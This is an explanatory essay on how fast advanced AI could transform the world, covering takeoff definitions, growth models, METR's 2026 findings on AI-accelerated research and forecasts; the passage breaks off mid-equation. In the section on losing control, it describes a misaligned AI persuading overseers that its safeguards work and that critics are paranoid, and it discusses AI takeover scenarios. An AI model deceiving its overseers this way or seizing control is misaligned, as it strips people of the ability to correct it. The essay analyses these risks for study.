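# How fast advanced AI could transform the world, and what the speed means for human survival

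## What is being timed: from human-level AI to a transformed world

AI takeoff is the period of change that would follow once artificial intelligence (AI) can do the work of human researchers. Such systems could design their own successors, invent new machines and medicines, and eventually run the factories that make them. Some researchers expect AI to remake technology and industry within months, others within a few years, and others gradually over decades. The speed affects how long people would have to notice and correct a dangerous mistake.

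### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. The definition includes cost because a system that thinks as well as a chemist but costs $10,000 an hour to run will replace few chemists. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "far better" as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

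Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If developers fail, the outcome safety researchers fear most is an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens and humans cannot stop them.

People use the term AGI in many senses. In 2026, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, collected definitions ranging from systems better than humans at most economically valuable work to a system with every cognitive capability humans have. Because AI is much better at some things than others, it could meet one definition years before another. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

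Takeoff speed is how quickly the world changes once AI can do the work of human researchers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, objects in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that both endpoints are hard to define. She prefers to time AI's effects on the outside world, though that leaves open which effect to time.

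### Five events that need separate clocks

Discussions of takeoff often merge five events: AI automates AI research, AI invents new technology, industry builds factories and power plants at scale, people and firms adopt the results, and humans lose the ability to change course.

The AI Futures Project considers AI research fully automated when AI makes every human researcher in the field obsolete. Partial automation is already speeding up the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Cotra (2026) recounts these findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

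How soon AI leads to a better battery or spacecraft depends on how good the AI is and how hard the technology is to invent. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that forecasters have studied only the AI. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated its own research, but it doubts that anyone has shown that a shortage of capable workers is the main thing holding back nanotechnology.

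A working design is also a long way from an industry. Somebody, or some robot, has to dig the ore, build the plant and connect the power. Then people have to want the product and regulators have to allow it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* marks this gap by separating "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff". Its capability milestones count the share of economic tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not any employer has let it. Adoption can hold back the technology itself, too. Products such as self-driving cars improve by failing in real conditions, and people may not want to be the test subjects, a point that Cotra puts to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as his own in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

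The fifth event is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, even if nobody notices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists it separately from visible takeover, when AI systems are plainly in charge, and expects people to lose their influence gradually. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption from AI could cause humans to lose control even if no AI gains it.

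### Losing control before the factories exist

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the point of no return could come years before the economy speeds up, and so before robots and power plants have visibly changed the landscape.

Kokotajlo starts from the premise that AI capabilities would cause both economic growth and loss of control, each after its own delay. To accelerate the whole world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. Companies then have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI may be able to gain political power without any of this. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to automate ordinary jobs, but it could be the power behind a political faction. Kokotajlo thinks even less may be needed. A misaligned AI might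 only have to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards work and that those asking for more are paranoid, after which its position would improve with time.

He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. So a modest technological lead can determine who governs long before it noticeably affects world output.

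That establishes little more than a possibility. Kokotajlo calls the arguments inconclusive, allows that the point of no return could equally come years after growth accelerates, and admits that colonial history has no clear counterpart to an alignment failure. Another difference is that the colonisers brought their own soldiers and ships, whereas an AI without automated industry would still need people to make its chips and keep the power on. Toner lists "self-sufficient AI" as a separate milestone because only then could AI do without humans for such work. Humans could therefore lose control well before automated factories exist, but an AI that killed everyone at that stage would probably cut off its own supplies.

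### Yardsticks

The usual measure of economic change is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. "Real" GDP is adjusted for price changes. Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. At a continuous growth rate *g*, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*, so an economy growing at 2% a year, roughly the rate of the richest countries for the past century, doubles in about 35 years (0.69 / 0.02). In Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, the host Rob Wiblin gave the range of informed forecasts for AI's peak effect on growth. In the lowest forecast, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which shortens the doubling time to 30 years. In the highest, the economy grows by 1,000% a year and doubles about every three and a half months.

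Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used GDP to define slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This definition is useful because people could check it. But GDP has a defect that matters most in the situation where people want to use it, as Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*.

Real growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, with each good weighted by its share of total spending. When machines make something very cheap, people usually end up spending a smaller share of their income on it, and its weight falls. Suppose robots double the output of clothes and furniture every year, and these have become so cheap that they take only 1% of spending. Everything else grows at 2%. Then measured growth is

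0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 3%.

A statistician would report a decent year, though the robots' output had doubled.

New goods can even lower measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and food grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. Yet as food becomes plentiful, they shift their spending to quartets, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. This has already partly happened with books. Anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, and readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

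Trammell grants that GDP tracks living standards well between countries and over the long run of a country's history, but it is a poor way to compare possible futures that contain different goods. A flat GDP figure would be weak evidence that technology had stalled. Trammell is about evenly split on whether real GDP growth will ever exceed ten times its current rate.

Measuring physical output avoids the problem of shifting prices. Both Trammell and Toner suggest tracking energy use, and one of Toner's milestones is a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold each year. Energy use is a good measure of how much industry has been built but a poor measure of what it achieves, because more efficient machines do more with less energy, and a new vaccine or pathogen would hardly change the total.

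Another approach is to estimate when particular technologies will arrive. Epoch AI wants researchers to define a technology concretely, state what they assume about the AI (how capable, how many copies, how fast), and then estimate how long the work would take. One precedent it gives is from 1903, when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI concedes that it chose its examples from successful predictions. Tsiolkovsky's calculation also didn't predict when a rocket would reach space, and for anyone timing a takeoff, predicting when something will happen is harder than showing that it is possible.

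Cotra's own measure is the speed of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average rate at which scientists and engineers have made discoveries and improved existing processes over the past 20 years or so, across fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at that earlier rate they would make each calendar year. An answer of 100 would mean a century of progress every year.

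This directly measures what people disagree about, and cheap goods do not distort it. But it is much harder to measure than GDP, because there is no agreed way to add a year of progress in batteries to a year of progress in spacecraft. It also mostly measures the speed of invention, so a high score would not show how many of the new machines existed, who was using them, or whether humans were still in charge.

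### Fast takeoff, slow takeoff and no takeoff

Cotra describes three scenarios on this scale. To compare them, she assumes in each that AI can do all the intellectual work of science by mid-2028.

The months view describes a fast takeoff, in which AI that has fully automated AI research improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely advances during that time. Then it speeds up sharply, and inventions that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days.

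In a slow takeoff, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only as machines take over the physical work that AI depends on, from chip production to power supply. On this view, the change is more gradual and people see signs of it before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

If there is no takeoff, automated research speeds up progress modestly, or only keeps it from slowing. The decades view is closest to this scenario, though it allows that AI could eventually change a great deal as firms and institutions slowly reorganize around it.

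Authors use the same takeoff labels for different speeds, which can confuse readers. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's scheme, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Cotra uses "slow" for what Bostrom calls "moderate".

Cotra claims that this one quantity lies behind most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago people argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even many who are not very worried about extinction expect AGI within ten years, or five, and she suspects that they stay calm because they expect little to happen afterwards. The stakes depend on the speed. A country six months ahead in AI would probably hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, if those six months became a lead of centuries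 in weapons, but not if the lead in weapons was also six months.

Her evidence comes mostly from conversations. She told 80,000 Hours about a 2024 panel where about seven of ten speakers thought it more likely than not that AI able to do everything humans can do would exist by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them, they switched to a weaker definition of AGI. That fits her claim, but it also suggests that the speakers agreed less about dates than they seemed to, because they meant different things by AGI. If Kokotajlo is right, the speed of invention also cannot be the whole explanation, because someone could expect physical technology to change slowly and still fear that humans will lose control early, through politics or persuasion.

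Still, different expectations about speed seem to explain why some people want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up. According to Cotra, people worried about extinction expect AI to overturn society in anywhere from a week to five years, and want to stretch that to perhaps ten. Those who want to accelerate AI expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35.

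## The case for months: self-improving AI and rapid invention

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case that advanced AI could transform the world within months. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They also expect the change to be fast, with the economy looking fairly ordinary until a superintelligence exists.

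In a 2021 debate with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, without a year of 3,000% growth first. He compared this to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which did not follow an attack a tenth as large the year before. An AI that made its own tools would not have to wait for the builders, regulators and customers who hold back world output. Christiano argued for gradual change but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

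### The steps, and how well Yudkowsky and Soares support them

The argument depends first on AI reaching the level of human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nothing rules this out, since brains made of ordinary matter can do research and training already gives AI abilities that nobody designed. They don't claim to know when it will happen. They compare the problem to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

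Next, they argue that a machine could think much faster than a person. The fastest neurons fire hundreds of times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. They calculate that even if a computer needed a thousand switching operations to do the work of one neural pulse, it could run human-quality thought about 10,000 times faster. A century of thinking would then take less than four days (100 years / 10,000 = 3.65 days). The argument is sound about what hardware permits, but they also assume that an AI able to do research would run near that speed, and a very large model might not.

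The next step is for AI to improve AI. Yudkowsky made his longest case for this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much further a mind improves when it uses its new abilities to improve itself. His main evidence is human evolution. Within a few million years, natural selection turned apes with brains about a third the size of ours into people who build spacecraft, and there is no sign that each gain was much harder to find than the last. This is decent evidence that modest changes to a mind can greatly increase what it can do, but weaker evidence about how much effort the next improvement would take a machine, because the brains that evolved were not used to design better ones.

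Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced AI would be dangerous even if it couldn't improve itself, because companies would keep improving it. In their book's fictional scenario, an AI named Sable puts off building a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals.

The step from superintelligence to new physical technology has the least support. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that far better technology, such as nanotechnology, is possible, since living cells already contain molecular machines that copy themselves. They also argue that a smarter mind would learn more from each experiment, but they assume it would need so few experiments that centuries of work would take months. They also assume an AI could get its first machines built by paying or tricking people in existing laboratories, before any effect appeared in economic figures.

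### How AI research could speed itself up

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI does the AI research, without needing more chips. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI that can do all of its research. The AI finds a better way to train models, so the same chips can now run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which find the next improvement sooner. But researchers pick the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the one before. Progress accelerates only if the AI researchers' total capacity grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

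Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expresses this contest as a single number, *r*, the returns to research. Each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. If *R* is that accumulated research, software efficiency is proportional to *R^r*. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research it gets through each month is proportional to software efficiency too. In suitable units, then,

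dR/dt = R^r.

In the solution, each doubling of *R* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2 the factor is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last and progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.8 the factor is 2^(0.2), or 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer and research slows down even though AI is doing it. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

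| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 9 hours | 12 months |

Reaching superintelligence within months of full automation requires either high returns or a very fast start. Crossing *r* = 1, which people often treat as the threshold for an explosion, isn't enough by itself. At *r* = 1.2, ten doublings still take almost three years, and they fit into six months only if the first one takes about a month.

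For any *r* above 1, the equation also gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (just under four years in the 1.2 row), which cannot happen. One reason is that learning a task must take some minimum amount of computation. As methods approach that minimum, improvements become scarce and *r* falls below 1.

Experiments are a more immediate limit. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and the number of chips is fixed. In the simple economic model that Cotra uses, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so a company needs four times the labour to double its research output. If that is right, the exponent in the equation halves and *r* would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, unless the estimate of *r* already accounts for scarce computing power. Better software partly offsets this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. The largest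 training runs also take months, and a new AI cannot contribute to research until its training is finished.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the speed and size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central estimate of *r* at the start is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They count years of progress at the recent pace, which includes the contribution of more and better chips.

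These estimates are guesses informed by how fast algorithms improved in the past, and the range for *r* includes both sharp acceleration and steady slowing. Even the less likely outcome, a decade of AI progress in a year, falls far short of centuries of technology in months. To produce that much technology so quickly, the AI at the end of the explosion would have to be extraordinarily good at inventing things.

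### What METR found inside Anthropic

Forecasters used to argue about these quantities with hardly any data from a company whose AI did much of its research. The best data so far come from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

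METR's headline figure, a doubled pace of improvement, applies to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear measure of success. The public evidence for it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Results from other ways of analysing the scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

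How the trend looks depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that the company made a single leap with Mythos, its largest line of models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) replotted the same scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. That is a smaller acceleration than METR's.

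METR's claim about the cause is harder to check. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It also thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. But Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed it from a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment of that evidence.

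The speedup may plausibly have come from reasoning training instead. In a comment on the METR findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the benefit of reasoning training a year later. METR's admission about late 2025 leaves room for this explanation. Reasoning training would raise the pace once, while AI that speeds up research should keep raising it.

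### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains that AI capabilities grow through more training compute and better software, and AI research assistants mainly help with the software. If software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total while compute grows as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how much of the speed-up AI caused.

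Better software requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to software, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas faster, so researchers need a larger boost to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a factor of around 10, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. She asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues.

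Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12. The match is striking, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. There are firmer numbers for how much the staff use AI. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his modelling. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives Anthropic figures showing that the company's model, Claude, was leading more than 26% of its research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who relied most on AI agents increased their use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day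 during the summer.

Such figures measure activity, and activity can grow much faster than discovery. Informed people also expected much less than METR found. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain how good Mythos was. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and in the private version of the same document the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

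METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described signs that this might come soon. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. So the doubling, if AI caused most of it, happened while humans were still doing essential work. That is hard to reconcile with an explosion that begins without warning. People inside AI companies can see acceleration coming, which doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because he was talking about the economy outside those companies.

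### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second company has since published a different kind of measurement. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a vast collection of writing and code, and later teach it to follow instructions or reason. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

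Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the prediction losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using loss as a basis for shared safety limits. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

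Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same sample of the company's own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

This looks like the second speed-up at OpenAI that we would expect if AI were driving research, but the company may just have been catching up. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the bend in the line as two years of research arriving together. OpenAI's own numbers fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in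 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply.

OpenAI admits that the measurement uses a small test sample. The company also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect comparisons with the earliest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

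Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad scale of capabilities, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Conversely, loss plunged in 2026 without an equally sharp rise in two broad capability indices. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Yudkowsky also remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, but weak evidence about how much of the speedup AI caused or what the next drop in loss will bring.

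### The forecasts after METR's report

The METR findings led the AI Futures Project to rewrite its forecasts within a week. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all judged that it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

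They read METR's results as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026. The speed-up put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario of a very fast takeoff. They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. One extends the trend in research taste, the ability to pick the most informative experiments. Taste matters because chips for experiments are scarce, and a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment in effect has twice as many chips. In the typical run of their full model that matches METR's results, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

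| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
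| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods draw on the same few months of data from one company, much of it self-reported. If reasoning training explains the change at Anthropic, several of them fail for the same reason. The full model also gives later dates when the group requires it to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

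The group's record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later they brought those dates forward sharply. They were right to respond to strong evidence, but if one report can move their forecast that far, it could easily move back.

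Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Christiano, who took the gradualist side in the 2021 debate, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel, an interviewer and essayist, expected until this year that superintelligence would take most of a decade. He now expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027.

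### Patel and the sceptics

Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI will improve similarly at AI research, because in both fields a machine can try many ideas and easily check which ones work.

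Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof. Great researchers also ask powerful questions and open new fields, and AI has shown little sign of doing either. Patel replies that AI companies don't need it to. Mathematicians prove theorems mainly to understand something, whereas an AI company can use any method that trains a better model, even if nobody understands why it works. He cites the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. An AI researcher he knows argues that people had the necessary ideas two years earlier and only had to combine them. This is a good reply, but the right combination always looks obvious in hindsight. The reply would be more convincing if an AI had already found something as important as the transformer.

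Other sceptics appeal to their own experience. One reader who uses AI all day at work told Patel that he saw nothing like an explosion. Patel largely accepts the observation in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, he says, and he still can't use it as a video editor. But a system that is good only at AI research could produce successors that are good at much else. He imagines it compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. His guess falls between the two thresholds Davidson and Houlden used. The reader's experience is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research, though it does show that narrow skill has not yet led to general competence.

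Cindy Wu raised a more serious objection on social media. She argues that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into scores that a system can pursue without cheating. If so, AI that is superb at raising scores would still need people to define them. Patel answers that good scores already exist, such as loss on unseen text. Others would be how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements in learning methods also tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at producing text and images.

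Wu's argument is stronger here, at least for now. GPT-4o and o3 show how much a single good score can leave out, and a system that trains hard on any list of tests may get better at the tests and little else. Patel's more convincing point is that AI research can speed up without perfect scores, since human researchers have made fast progress with flawed ones.

Wu also suspects that the real bottleneck is data. To test this, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the gains in pretraining than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers learned to filter it and to generate artificial text, and AI might take over that work. That weakens the objection for pretraining, but it doesn't settle how AI would get data for skills that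 people learn over years on a job, where most of what matters isn't written down.

### From better software to new machines

Even if AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them within a year, as optimists about self-improvement expect, the months view still depends on that AI transforming the physical world. None of the evidence from 2026 tests whether it could. METR measured scores on well-specified tasks and said the link between those scores and wider abilities was uncertain. OpenAI measured how well its models predict the company's own code.

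Patel expects AI research to accelerate because a program can check an idea quickly and cheaply, then try another. That gives a reason to doubt that other fields would accelerate as much. A battery chemist has to charge and discharge a cell for months to learn how it ages, and a doctor has to wait to see whether a patient recovers. Research in those fields might have lower returns than in software, and the AI could not raise them by rewriting its own code.

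Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this describes how humans invent things. A mind far better than ours might work out from existing data what takes us a thousand trials to discover, and run only a handful of trials itself. That could be true, but faster AI research isn't evidence for it. Researchers could test it by asking AI to design drugs, catalysts and machines, then comparing how many trials each design needs before it works with how many a human team would have needed.

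## The case for years: a century of progress in a decade

Some researchers accept that AI may soon improve itself quickly but doubt that it could then invent centuries of technology from a handful of experiments. They expect laboratories, factories and clinical trials to slow it down at first, but they also expect it to find ways around those obstacles within years, leading to about a century of technological progress in a decade. That pace scores 10 on Cotra's scale, which measures years of progress per calendar year.

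*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, gives the fullest argument for this view and covers technology as a whole. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar estimate for biology and medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

### The last century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 all happening by 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. In less than eight months, governments set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union.

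If a century of events had been compressed into a decade, American leaders would have had three months between the launch of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima to decide what to do with the bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo, would have had less than an hour to do it. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

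If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. But people would not think, talk or learn any faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such a decade to living through the whole century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

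The thought experiment shows why such a pace would be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect it. It also assumes that much more than research speeds up. The Moon landing took factories, launch pads and hundreds of thousands of workers, and AI that only sped up invention would not have supplied them.

### How fast AI research effort could grow

Progress could reach that pace because the amount of research AI could do is growing far faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, if the trends of early 2025 continued, the number of AI researchers companies could run would grow about 25-fold every year. The computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability was falling tenfold (2.5 × 10 = 25).

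The tenfold figure is the less well supported of the two. It rests partly on a fall in prices, from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a slightly better model by early 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that running costs should fall as fast as effective training compute grows. That measure combines more chips with better algorithms, and it was growing more than tenfold a year. But a calculation in their footnote implies that effective training compute must quadruple to halve running costs. Costs would then fall only about 3.2-fold a year, and the AI workforce would grow about eightfold.

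Their argument still holds, because their conservative case needs only fivefold growth a year. They measure growth from parity, when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the conservative case, a lack of electrical power has stopped training runs from getting bigger by then, and no software intelligence explosion follows. Each year, computing power for running models still doubles and algorithms still improve 2.5-fold, so research effort grows ten million-fold in a decade. (One sentence in the paper gives ten billion, but its table and model use ten million.) In their aggressive case, with a software intelligence explosion, effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

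They think parity is likely within two decades and could well come within one. They also allow that a few years might pass between parity and the first surge of new technology.

### From research effort to progress

Ten times as many researchers would not make ten times as much progress. People working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and the easy ideas go first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard equation from growth economics:

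growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

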